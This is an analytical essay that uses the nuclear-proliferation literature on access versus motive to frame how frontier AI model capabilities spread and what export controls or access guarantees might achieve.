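# Supply-Side and Demand-Side Explanations of How Frontier AI Capabilities Spread

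## The two explanations and the terms needed to apply them to AI

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. Some political scientists think the weapons spread mainly when states gain access to the technology, while others think they spread mainly when states have a strong enough motive to acquire them. The same disagreement applies to the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A handful of companies build these models first, and other companies, governments and private users acquire similar abilities later. Sensible policy depends on whether access or motive determines who acquires these abilities and how soon.

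Early nuclear forecasters assumed that countries able to build nuclear weapons would build them. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey observed that every country able to build atomic weapons had done so. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who recounts both statements in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, traces Kennedy's warning to a secret study by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The study named eight likely newcomers: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built a weapon.

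Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, list the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Many more could have tried. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 states that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, the two ways of making the explosive material for a bomb, and only ten that ever had weapons. (The tenth, South Africa, dismantled its six warheads in 1989.)

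Robichaud argues in Asterisk that most governments weighed the costs and benefits of the bomb and decided against it. Kroenig (2009) argues nearly the opposite in *Importing the Bomb*, that which states acquired nuclear weapons depended mostly on which were able to get them and much less on which wanted them.

### Supply and demand

In a supply-side explanation, a technology spreads mainly because actors gain the means to acquire it, through their own capacity or outside help. In a demand-side explanation, it spreads mainly because some actors want it enough to pursue it, while others who could acquire it choose not to. Political scientists also call the means "opportunity" and the desire "willingness".

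Israel's case fits the supply-side explanation. According to Kroenig, the Israeli nuclear programme in 1958 consisted of an atomic-energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built a large reactor and a plutonium-separation plant at Dimona, gave Israel a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend French tests. By 1967 Israel could assemble its first weapon.

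Sweden fits the demand-side explanation. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, judges that by 1968 the country had a programme capable of producing weapons within a few years. Cole (1996), in *Atomic Bombast*, dates that readiness to the late 1950s. Sweden nevertheless ended the programme. Its leaders reasoned that a small arsenal would make the country a likelier target in a war between the superpowers, and the governing Social Democrats could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and a nuclear force all at once. Public opinion had also turned against the bomb. Cole concludes that politics, rather than a lack of technology, ended the programme.

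Neither case fits one explanation alone. French help would have achieved little if Israel had not wanted a bomb, and Jonter counts American efforts to discourage the Swedes among the reasons they gave up. Cole says outright that a state needs both the ability and the will. The two camps disagree about which of these was usually missing when a state ended up without the weapon.

### Two meanings of supply

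The word "supply" covers both a state's own capacity and a supplier's willingness to help, and conflating them causes a good deal of confusion. Capacity means factories, engineers, electricity and money at home. Kroenig criticizes earlier statistical work for measuring only this and ignoring what foreign governments provide. A supplier can provide a proven design, which saves the recipient's scientists years of design work. It can also send technicians who know from experience how to keep an unreliable plant running, which can't be learned from blueprints. Help also lowers the recipient's costs, and it can come so fast that hostile governments notice too late to do much.

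A country builds its own capacity over decades, but whether it gets help depends on another government's decision. Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, argues that strategy explains these decisions better than money, the usual explanation. A new nuclear power most constrains the countries strong enough to invade it, so those countries have the most to lose by helping. A supplier is more likely to help if it is too weak to threaten the recipient, if the two share an enemy, or if the supplier does not rely on a superpower that would object. Egypt shows that refusal can matter. Beginning in the 1960s, it asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive nuclear technology. Both refused, and Egypt still has no nuclear weapons.

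A country may gain a capable AI model because its own engineers trained one or because a foreign company published one for reasons unrelated to that country. Both count as supply, but a tally of the country's chips and researchers would reflect only the model trained at home.

Some scholars think the split between supply and demand hides too much. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that the two reinforce each other. A government in a hurry spends more and so builds capacity faster, while existing capacity lets supporters of a bomb argue that the last step is easy. Monteiro and Debs, in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, offer a strategic-interaction explanation, in which spread depends on how a would-be acquirer, its rivals and its allies respond to one another. They argue that a weak state lacks the will to build a bomb if it has a reliable,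 powerful ally, and the opportunity if it doesn't.

### What a frontier model consists of

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power, but its wider definition includes specialised models and the systems that developers build on top of them. Because the frontier moves, a model can fall behind it without changing. A country that obtains last year's best model has something useful, but it no longer has a frontier model. Nuclear weapons differ in this respect, because a bomb of 1945 design is still a nuclear weapon.

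A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. In the first and largest stage, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller and more selective material, to make it good at particular tasks or to train it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model and can remove those refusals.

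Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model, and the chips that supply it. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) compares advanced AI chips to the machinery that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium, because neither a model nor a bomb can be made without the physical input. The comparison applies to making a model but not to copying one. Each additional bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, whereas copying a model takes only disk space, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the copy.

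An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to a service run by its developer or a partner, and the weights stay on the provider's machines. Many people say "open source" when they mean open-weight. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* gives the example of Llama 3, which Meta introduced as open source although it withheld the training data and part of the code. The weights matter most for the spread of capabilities because they are the product of long and expensive training.

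### The routes by which a capability spreads

A capability can reach new hands in five ways:

- Open release: the developer publishes the weights, and anyone may copy them.
- Leak or theft: somebody passes on or steals weights that the developer meant to restrict.
- Replication: another team builds a model of similar capability without obtaining the original's weights.
- Distillation: another team trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities.
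- Paid access: the developer keeps the weights and sells the use of the model.

In practice the routes overlap. In February 2023 Meta invited researchers to apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several public websites, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The next month a Stanford University group fine-tuned LLaMA on text from an OpenAI model to make Alpaca, for less than $600. This distillation was cheap partly because Meta had already paid for the underlying model. The group later took Alpaca offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for rebuilding it stayed online.

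The Centre for Future Generations defines AI proliferation more narrowly, as rapid spread through free access, leaks or theft. With all three routes, nobody can recall the weights once they are public. But the definition leaves out replication and distillation, which securing the weights does not prevent.

The routes also differ in how much they require of the recipient. Downloading a free model takes only mild interest, while replicating one takes years of commitment and a large budget. So if we know only that a capability has reached a country, we can infer little about how much anyone there wanted it.

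### Four degrees of having a capability

Nuclear analysts have long been careless about what it means for a country to be "capable". In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that 40 countries or more had the know-how for nuclear weapons, but added that they would also need fissile material. Sagan traces how others repeated the remark without that condition, until Greenpeace claimed that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb within months. Some scholars' indices were worse. One rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to a weapon in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one five years later, because the index counted chemical plants and car assembly but did not require plutonium or enriched uranium.

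"Having" frontier AI is open to the same muddle, and it helps to separate four degrees.

| Degree | What the holder can do | What others can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model as a service | Apply it to whatever the provider permits | The service itself, at any time |
| Holding the weights | Run and modify the model without asking anyone | Newer models, and the chips to run this one at scale |
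| Being able to train an equivalent | Rebuild the capability and attempt the next one | Foreign chips, chipmaking equipment and expertise |
| Being able to do so without foreign inputs | All of this from domestic resources | Nothing essential |

The cost rises steeply from row to row, from a subscription for using the service to a domestic chip industry for training without foreign inputs. The nearest nuclear counterpart to that last degree is what Sagan calls self-sufficiency, the ability to produce a weapon eventually with no outside help. He distinguishes this from latency, which is how quickly a state could produce one from where it now stands. No country has built nuclear weapons in complete self-sufficiency. Even the United States and the Soviet Union drew on foreign scientists, and on spies. Judged against that history, a country that trains excellent models on imported chips is in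 an ordinary position.

Specifying the degree also ensures that the two explanations address the same question. Nearly every government may want its officials to use a frontier model, while very few want to pay for a national supply chain behind one. Whether "demand for frontier AI" is high or low therefore depends on the degree.

### Why the diagnosis matters

Wilson (2018), in *Strengthening Nonproliferation*, describes the effort against nuclear spread as two rings. The older, inner ring consists of alliances such as NATO, which limit demand because a protected state has less need for its own bomb. The outer ring, which developed around the Non-Proliferation Treaty from about 1970, restricts the supply of technology and materials. Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American nuclear specialists have been divided since 1945 over which approach to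 rely on more. Braun and Chyba favor using both approaches.

AI policy has both supply-side and demand-side tools. Export controls on chips, better security around weights and limits on open release act on supply by denying inputs. Reassurance acts on demand, and its most concrete form would be an access guarantee, which is a credible promise that a state can keep using another country's models, comparable to an ally's promise of nuclear protection.

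Suppose a government pays for a national model because it fears that a foreign provider will one day cut it off. Denying the government chips may slow the project, but it also confirms the fear. Now suppose another government has no such fear, and its agencies run a foreign open-weight model simply because it was free. Promising this government access would address a worry it doesn't have. Only the developer's decision about whether to publish the model could have changed the outcome.

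AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that comparing AI governance to nuclear policy inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. This is a fair criticism of copying nuclear institutions, but it has less force against asking whether access or motive drives the spread of AI capabilities. Access guarantees also work differently in AI. An ally under nuclear protection never gets to use the bomb, but a state with guaranteed access to AI would use the capability every day. A guarantee that removes the state's reason to train its own model would therefore also spread the capability. Nuclear suppliers could also offer reactor fuel while withholding enrichment, whereas Klyman and Piliero find no such division in AI, where a system that helps chemists design drugs could help someone else make a nerve poison.

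## What research on nuclear weapons found about access and motive

Early research on why nuclear weapons spread focused on motive. Historians and political scientists reconstructed individual governments' decisions to work out why each had wanted the bomb or turned it down. In the 2000s, other scholars began comparing nearly every country, year by year, and gave more weight to access. More recent work treats each acquisition as the outcome of a contest between a state that wants the weapon and the states that oppose its getting one.

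### Why governments want the bomb

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) set out three models of why states seek nuclear weapons, based on security, domestic politics and norms. In the security model, a state seeks them when it faces a military threat that it cannot meet any other way. Most American officials and scholars in the mid-1990s thought this was the obvious explanation, but Sagan called it dangerously inadequate by itself.

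In the security model, a state whose rival acquires nuclear weapons must build its own or find a nuclear-armed ally. Each new arsenal threatens another state, so the weapons spread from rival to rival. Stalin demanded a Soviet bomb in August 1945 because Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power. China wanted one after American nuclear threats in the 1950s, India after China's test in 1964, and Pakistan after India's in 1974. The model can also explain South Africa's reversal. The country built its weapons while it feared Soviet-backed forces in the region, including the Cuban troops who had been arriving in Angola since 1975. Its government reportedly planned to reveal the arsenal in a crisis, and if necessary test a weapon over the ocean, hoping to shock the United States into intervening on its side. By 1989 the danger of a Soviet-led attack had almost disappeared, and the government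 halted the programme.

The domestic politics model starts from the fact that a bomb can serve a politician, a laboratory or a branch of the armed forces whether or not it serves the country. India's 1974 test fits this model. It came ten years after China's, even though the two countries had fought a war in 1962. Supporters of the security model attribute the delay to the long technical work. But Prime Minister Indira Gandhi decided on the test with a small circle of advisers in which nuclear scientists were prominent and the military was not. Her government was facing strikes, inflation and falling support, and the test made her more popular for a while.

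In the norms model, having or renouncing nuclear weapons symbolizes what kind of state a country is. President Charles de Gaulle treated the French bomb as a mark of great-power rank. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later changed what other governments regarded as respectable. In the 1990s, Ukraine sent the warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union to Russia, partly because keeping them would have made the new state an outcast.

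Sagan concluded that each model explains some cases well and others poorly. But the same case often fits several models. French leaders, for example, wanted prestige, but they also doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Europe. A historian who already knows the outcome can nearly always find a threat, a lobby or a symbol to explain it.

Etel Solingen argues, more specifically, that demand depends on how leaders stay in office. Leaders whose supporters depend on exports and foreign investment avoid weapons programmes, which would put both at risk. Leaders who rely on protected industries and nationalist movements have less to lose abroad and can use the bomb to rally support at home. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, write that decisions to abandon nuclear weapons since the 1970s have been closely associated with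 decisions to embrace the world economy. They count the South Korean president Park Chung-hee as an early adopter of economic openness, in 1964. Park fits the argument poorly, though, because his government began a secret weapons programme in the 1970s and gave it up only under heavy American pressure.

Hymans (2006), in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, looks instead at the individual leader. He argues that nobody can calculate the consequences of going nuclear, so the leaders who choose it do so out of fear of an outside enemy combined with pride in their own nation. He calls these leaders oppositional nationalists and tries to identify them by counting how they describe other countries in their major speeches. Among Australian prime ministers over some thirty years, two stood out on this measure: John Gorton, the only one who tried to get a bomb, and William McMahon, who tried to stop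 him. The method may narrow the list of leaders worth watching, but on this evidence it cannot distinguish leaders who want a bomb from those who oppose getting one.

### How outside help and civilian technology matter

No motive matters much if a state cannot act on it. Iraq spent billions of dollars but never built a bomb. Between 1981 and 1991, it tried centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers before it settled on an electromagnetic method of enriching uranium.

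Kroenig argues that sensitive nuclear assistance often explains why some states succeed in building a bomb and others fail. He defines this as help designing or building a weapon, the supply of a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help building a plant that can make such material. He excludes research reactors, power reactors, uranium mining and missiles. On this account, much of the history of the bomb is a chain of transfers. The Soviet Union supplied China with parts for enrichment and plutonium plants from 1958 to 1960, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. That motive fits Kroenig's theory that suppliers help states with which they share an enemy. In the 1980s China gave Pakistan enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. Pakistan then passed technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through the scientist A. Q. Khan.

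Help was often not enough, however. Kroenig lists twelve countries that received it up to 2000. China, Israel and Pakistan had the bomb by then, and North Korea tested one in 2006. The other eight (Japan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria and Libya) have none, although Libya had received enrichment technology and a weapon design. Egypt is also a problem for the argument because Kroenig presents it as a country that failed for lack of a supplier, yet his list has France helping it with plutonium separation in 1980.

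Most nuclear trade is civilian and much less sensitive. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examines more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to finish them, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian training and equipment make a weapon cheaper to build, so a government needs less provocation to try.

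Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries generating nuclear electricity or building reactors to do so were not significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries with a weapons programme, those that also had an energy programme were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that reactors add technical capacity but thinks two political effects cancel much of it out.

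A nuclear energy programme restrains a country from building weapons in two ways. First, it makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and put under pressure, because the country buys regularly from foreign firms, has reactors and research centres that intelligence agencies can watch, and usually accepts inspections. Second, a country that relies on imported fuel and equipment loses more if its suppliers impose sanctions. Miller adds that worried governments, especially the American one, created most of these restraints deliberately. He suggests that the old fear of reactors leading to bombs therefore helped keep it from coming true.

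Fuhrmann and Miller contradict each other less than they seem to. Fuhrmann counts agreements to train scientists or supply a research reactor, but such an agreement does not give a country an energy programme as Miller defines it. A statistically insignificant result also does not prove that there is no effect, particularly with so few weapons programmes to compare. But Miller's mechanism raises a problem for every supply-side study. If suppliers attach conditions to dangerous technology, the historical record shows the combined effect of the technology and the conditions, not how the technology would have spread without them.

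### How the statistical studies work

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a dataset that divides proliferation into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing a weapon, and acquiring one. They found that proliferation was associated with economic development, external threats, the lack of a security guarantee from a great power, and weak ties to the world economy. Their results therefore support explanations based on both access and motive.

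They used two techniques. A multinomial logit sorts each country in each year into one of several categories and estimates how the country's circumstances change the odds of each. A hazard model estimates the risk that a country takes a step in a given year if it has not taken it already. In the common version, the Cox model, the risk is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline that depends only on time, each x is a condition such as having a rival, and each b is a coefficient that the computer estimates. If a condition is either present or absent, its presence multiplies the risk by exp(b).

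The results depend heavily on how the researcher measures each concept. Kroenig borrowed most of his measures from Singh and Way. A country has "industrial capacity" if it makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. It counts as under threat if it has at least one enduring rivalry, meaning a long series of military confrontations with the same opponent. It counts as protected if it belongs to a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state. Kroenig added his own variable for sensitive assistance and applied the Cox model to 5,901 yearly observations of 156 countries from 1945 to 2000.

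The table converts Kroenig's coefficients into multiples of the yearly risk of acquiring a weapon. The ranges follow from his standard errors.

| Condition | Best estimate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive nuclear assistance | 8 times the risk | 2 to 28 times |
| Industrial capacity above the threshold | 31 times | 14 to 66 times |
| At least one enduring rivalry | 11 times | 0.7 to 158 times |
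| Defence pact with a nuclear-armed state | 0.17 times | 0.02 to 1.3 times |
| Full democracy compared with full autocracy | 10 times | 1.4 to 69 times |

Kroenig reads his results as strong support for the supply side and modest support for the demand side. Industry and assistance both clearly raise the risk, but the study gives very little reason to think that motive matters less than access. The best estimate for having a rival is higher than the one for receiving assistance, and a nuclear-armed ally appears to cut the risk by about five-sixths, though these demand-side estimates are far more uncertain. Kroenig also describes the effect of democracy as small, at 12 per cent, but that is the effect of one point on a twenty-point scale, whereas a country either receives assistance or does not. Over the whole scale, democracy's effect is about as large as that of assistance.

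### Why starting and finishing have different causes

The *Codebook and Data Notes* (2006) for Jo and Gartzke's statistical study separates having a programme to produce nuclear weapons from possessing them. The study, *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), measured a country's latent capacity more directly than steel and electricity can, by counting resources such as uranium deposits, nuclear scientists and chemical engineers. Security threats and technical capability predicted which states began programmes. The main predictors of which states possessed weapons were security threats, economic capability and domestic politics.

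A technical base makes starting a nuclear weapons programme look feasible, but money and political endurance matter more later on. A government can start with a few physicists, a secret budget and a decision by a handful of people. To finish, it has to pay for plants and specialists over many years and keep going through changes of leadership and foreign pressure.

The causes also differ for a purely statistical reason. Every government with a weapons programme already wants a bomb to some degree, so differences in desire among them are small and explain little. When Kroenig restricts the comparison to the 18 countries with programmes, neither rivalry nor alliance still has a statistically significant effect, while sensitive assistance still multiplies the risk about fourfold. This comparison understates the importance of motive, which had most of its effect earlier, by determining which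 countries were among the 18.

The distinction also helps with the confusing results on democracy. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, note that studies have repeatedly found that regime type has little or no effect on the decision to pursue nuclear weapons. Kroenig's large estimate is for acquisition. Both could be right if democracies are no more likely than dictatorships to start a weapons program but more likely to complete one. With nine acquisitions in the data, though, the difference could equally be due to chance.

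### Capable states that abstained

Most states capable of building nuclear weapons have not built them, so capability alone does not determine whether a state does. According to Hymans, only about a fifth of the states that could have built nuclear weapons by 2006 had done so, and the gap between the number of capable states and the number of armed ones had been wide for decades. Whitlark and Mehta, using a stricter test of capability, put the share at nearly a third.

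Hymans directs this criticism at "realists", scholars who assume that any state in a dangerous world benefits from the bomb. They believe that states are held back only by technical obstacles or, according to some realists, by having a reliable ally, so they have repeatedly predicted waves of proliferation that did not come. Some realists reply that the treaty system and its controls on technology prevented the wave. Hymans answers that the technical capacity to build the bomb had already spread widely before international inspections became credible in the late 1990s, so supply controls cannot explain why so few states used that capacity.

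The argument is strong against the claim that capacity makes a bomb nearly inevitable, but weaker against Kroenig's position. Capacity cannot explain why only some of the countries able to build a bomb do so, but it explains a great deal when the comparison covers the whole world, including the many countries that could never have tried. Each side tends to choose the comparison that favors its own explanation.

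### Rivals, allies and competing suppliers

Hymans's count does not explain why some states that could build a bomb didn't. They may not have wanted one, or someone may have stopped them. Debs and Monteiro (2016) argue in *Nuclear Politics* that studying a single government's wishes or means cannot settle this, because other governments react to what it does.

In their theory, a state acquires a nuclear weapon when it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if the security benefit (B) is worth more than the programme's cost (C). It has the opportunity if its enemies cannot credibly threaten to attack the programme first. Such a threat is credible when an enemy's losses from a preventive war (W) would be smaller than its losses from living with the new arsenal (L). The state therefore acquires a weapon when B > C and W > L.

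"Opportunity" here means being left alone to finish the weapon, whereas for Kroenig it means being technically able to build it. This changes the prediction for weak states. A weak country facing a strong enemy would gain the most from a bomb, so B is large. But its weakness also makes it easy to attack, so W is small, and the enemy is likely to strike or to frighten it into giving up. Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 is an example. A strong country is hard to attack but usually has less need of the bomb. A state without an ally will therefore get the bomb only if it is both powerful and seriously threatened. The Soviet Union met both conditions. Some senior American officials wanted to attack it before it could build a bomb, but the United States never did.

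An ally's reliable protection removes a state's reason to build a bomb, but partial protection may deter an attack on the weapons programme while leaving the state afraid enough to continue it. Chicago Policy Review's *Advancing the Study of Nuclear (Non)proliferation* (2017), which summarizes a literature review by Debs and Monteiro, explains that a powerful patron can force a weak state to stop by threatening to withdraw its protection. This threat works badly on a stronger state, which can manage without the patron, so a firmer promise of protection works better.

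This theory explains several things that are puzzling under simpler theories, such as why so many threatened but weak countries have no bomb, and why more than a dozen states began programmes with a military side and then dropped them. Its weakness is in its measurements, because Monteiro and Debs decide case by case how threatened each state was, how strong it was compared with its enemies and how well its allies protected it. They publish their rules and sources, but they already know whether each state got the bomb, which could bias their judgements.

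Timing and information also matter in a model by Bas and Coe (2016), whose summary the Rising Powers Initiative reproduces. In the model, a rival watches a nuclear programme and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. If the rival misjudges the programme's progress, it may act too late or start a war over a bomb that was far from ready. Delaying a programme or watching it more closely can even encourage proliferation in this model.

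Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, assumes that some states want the bomb, mainly for security, and studies how easily they can buy what they need. In her account, suppliers compete for market share, and buyers play them off against one another to get better equipment with fewer conditions. Even a buyer negotiating with a single firm benefits, because that firm knows it has competitors. Great powers, which Gheorghe calls thwarters, try to prevent dangerous sales. They do this best when one of them dominates the world and worst when several compete.

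Gheorghe's theory predicts that acquisitions should become rarer as the United States and the Soviet Union learned to cooperate, and rarer still after the Soviet collapse. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974 (about one every four years), two from 1975 to 1990 (one every eight years) and one from 1991 to 2014 (one in 24 years). These figures fit the theory, but three periods are a very small sample, and other explanations are possible. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the states most eager for a bomb may have been the first to get one. Still, her work corrects earlier studies, which tended to treat each transfer as a separate decision. One supplier's refusal achieves much less if another is ready to sell.

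### How much the evidence can bear

Only nine of Kroenig's 5,901 observations record a country acquiring a bomb, and only three of those nine countries had received sensitive assistance. The result held when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan from the data one at a time. This is somewhat reassuring, but each test still included the other two countries. The ranges in the table above are wide because there are so few cases.

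A harder problem is that supply follows demand. Governments that want a bomb look for help, so help and bombs would be linked even if the help achieved little. Chicago Policy Review reports that Fuhrmann recognized this difficulty. The problem is worse if Kroenig is right that suppliers favor states with which they share an enemy, because help then goes disproportionately to states that have enemies, and those states have the strongest motive to build a bomb. Consistent with this, recipients in his data had an enduring rival in 76 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 27 per cent for other countries.

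Kroenig responded by matching recipients with similar countries that had received no help, so that the two groups were nearly equal in industry, rivalry, income and so on. The estimated effect of assistance then rose from about eight times the risk to more than thirteen. This is a serious response, but matching can balance only what a researcher has measured, and nobody has measured how badly each government wanted a bomb. Pakistan, the clearest case, wanted one enough to obtain help from two foreign governments.

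The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is also hard to isolate, because governments that don't want a bomb have little reason not to join. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a tally of 13 statistical studies. Six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

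Scholars also disagree about the basic facts. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, note that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, and that researchers seldom check whether other plausible dates would change their findings. Kroenig did check other acquisition dates, and his results held. Montgomery and Sagan add that the usual variables leave out prestige and bureaucratic power. Scholars even dispute which states had weapons programmes. Many confidently include Argentina's military government of the 1970s, but according to Hymans it regarded the bomb as a "strategic absurdity".

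Such judgements then pass from one study to the next. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built a model to forecast proliferation and checked its predictions for past years against Singh and Way's classification, which they treated as correct. If that classification is wrong about a country, a forecast that agrees with it is also wrong.

In 2016, the political scientist Mark Bell tested 31 variables from earlier statistical studies of nuclear proliferation. He checked whether each variable's effect survived when he changed which other variables he included. He also used cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests its predictions on the rest, and random forests, a machine-learning method that can pick up complicated combinations of causes. Solingen and Malnight, in their reply to Bell, report his finding that no variable consistently explained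 or predicted proliferation, and that the models did little better on new cases than an extremely simple one.

Bell's result suggests that it is hard to forecast the next nuclear state from statistical data, though Bell acknowledges that it does not show that threats or foreign help have no effect. Solingen and Malnight think that part of the problem is poor measures. A threat affects policy only through how a country's leaders perceive it, and trade's share of the economy is a poor measure of whether the ruling coalition depends on foreign markets. This would explain why Singh and Way found an effect of economic integration and Kroenig found none. The objection is reasonable, but it also gives Solingen a way to discount the tests that her theory has failed. Her preferred remedy, close comparison of cases, relies on the same kind of expert judgement that makes the coding of nuclear programmes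 controversial.

### What is firm enough to carry to another technology

The best-established finding is that many more states could have built nuclear weapons than did. A rough count is enough to show this, and it holds under stricter or looser definitions of capability. But a much larger share of those who can have AI models may want them, because the models are cheap to copy and useful every day.

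There is also solid evidence that access matters, at least in a modest form. Some industrial base is nearly a requirement, and the histories of Israel, China and Pakistan show in detail how outside help shortened the work. The claim that help raises the risk of proliferation eightfold is less well supported. It rests on three successful recipients that probably wanted weapons more than most, and it should not be applied outside the nuclear data.

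External threat is the best-supported motive for seeking nuclear weapons. Case histories, Singh and Way's results, and Jo and Gartzke's results all support it. The effect of a threat depends heavily on whether the state has a dependable ally and whether its enemies can stop it from building the weapons. Findings on the effects of democracy, trade and treaty membership are too unsettled to rely on.

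Jo and Gartzke's distinction between starting a weapons program and finishing one is probably the most useful idea to borrow, because it applies to any technology that takes years to acquire. Researchers will underrate motive if they study only actors that have already begun, and will underrate access if they study only actors that have the means.

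## Turning the explanations into predictions about AI

Once a country has a frontier model, an analyst can easily credit either its engineers or its ambitions. To test the supply-side and demand-side explanations against each other, the analyst therefore has to work out in advance what each one predicts. Those predictions depend on who counts as an acquirer and what counts as having the capability.

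### Choosing the acquirer and the capability

Researchers on nuclear proliferation study states because only states have built the bomb, but most AI developers are companies. According to Klyman and Piliero, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. The state is still the right unit for studying export controls or alliances, but a firm decides how to use its chips and whether to publish its weights. For studying misuse, the right unit may be a criminal or terrorist group, which will probably never train a large model but can download one. A study that records only that "the country" acquired a model mixes these units and hides their different motives. For example, a government may want a national model for its army while the company training it wants customers.

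The outcome must also be defined carefully, because the nuclear stages of exploring, pursuing and acquiring a weapon apply to AI only if each stage refers to a particular degree of having the capability. For example, a government that funds a national model is pursuing the ability to train, even if its ministries have used foreign models for years.

Because the frontier moves, the level of capability should also stay fixed, for example at that of the best model of January 2026. The date on which an actor matches that model does not change when better models are released.

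### Value, cost and the effect of a control

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, treats acquisition as a comparison of value and cost. In symbols, actor i acquires a capability at the first time t when

Vᵢ > Cᵢ(t)

where V is what the capability is worth to that actor and C is what it would cost, given the actor's chips, staff and outside help. The cost of a capability that somebody has already demonstrated tends to fall, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More and more actors therefore find it worth acquiring, and a control can weaken although the policy stays the same.

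A supply-side explanation attributes most of the differences between actors to C, and a demand-side explanation attributes them to V. In a strategic-interaction explanation, C and V both depend on what other actors do. For example, having one's own model becomes less valuable when an ally guarantees access and more valuable when a rival makes progress.

Suppose a control multiplies the cost by k. Actors that value the capability at more than the new cost will pay, and those that value it at less than the old cost were not ready to acquire it anyway. The control changes the immediate decision only for those in between. An actor that was just about to acquire has to wait until the cost has fallen by a factor of k:

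delay = T × log₂ k

where T is the time in which the cost halves. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, which means that it halves roughly every six months. At that rate, a control that doubles the cost buys six months, and one that raises it tenfold buys about 20 months. But this assumes that the control does not make anyone want the capability more or look harder for a substitute, which is just what a demand-side analyst would expect it to do.

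### What each explanation predicts

| Question | Supply-side explanation | Demand-side explanation | Strategic-interaction explanation | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acquires? | Actors with chips and skilled staff, or with a willing supplier | Actors with a strong reason; many capable ones abstain | Actors that lack dependable access through an ally and that rivals cannot stop | Yes, about capable actors with weak motives |
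| In what order? | The best equipped first, then those that receive help | The most motivated first, among those able to pay | Rivals soon after one another; allies with guaranteed access late or never | Partly; all would put the United States and China near the front |
| How quickly? | Faster as costs fall, with a jump after each transfer | Faster after an event that raises the value | Faster when a rival advances or a cut-off seems likely | Yes, about what comes before a speed-up |
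| What if a control is imposed? | Acquisition slows most where actors depend most on the denied input | Committed actors spend more and find substitutes | Dependent states give way, strong rivals build their own, and other suppliers may step in | Yes |
| What if a control is lifted? | Acquisition rises quickly, even among actors with modest motives | Little changes among actors that had no use for the capability | National programmes continue unless governments trust the new access to last | Yes |

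American and Chinese leadership in AI can't show which explanation is right, because both countries have enormous capacity and strong motives. Countries with high capacity but weak motives, or the reverse, are more informative. The supply-side explanation would be supported if rich, technically advanced countries with no special worry about access train their own frontier models anyway, or if eager but poorly equipped countries spend heavily and fail. The demand-side explanation would be supported if many well-equipped countries choose not to train them.

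Debs and Monteiro advise reassuring strong allies and pressuring weak ones, and the strategic-interaction predictions about controls apply that advice to AI. A guarantee of access should persuade an ally that could train its own model not to do so, while the threat of losing the service should discourage an ally that could not from trying. Neither would have much effect on a hostile rival, and stopping one would depend on a credible threat of attack.

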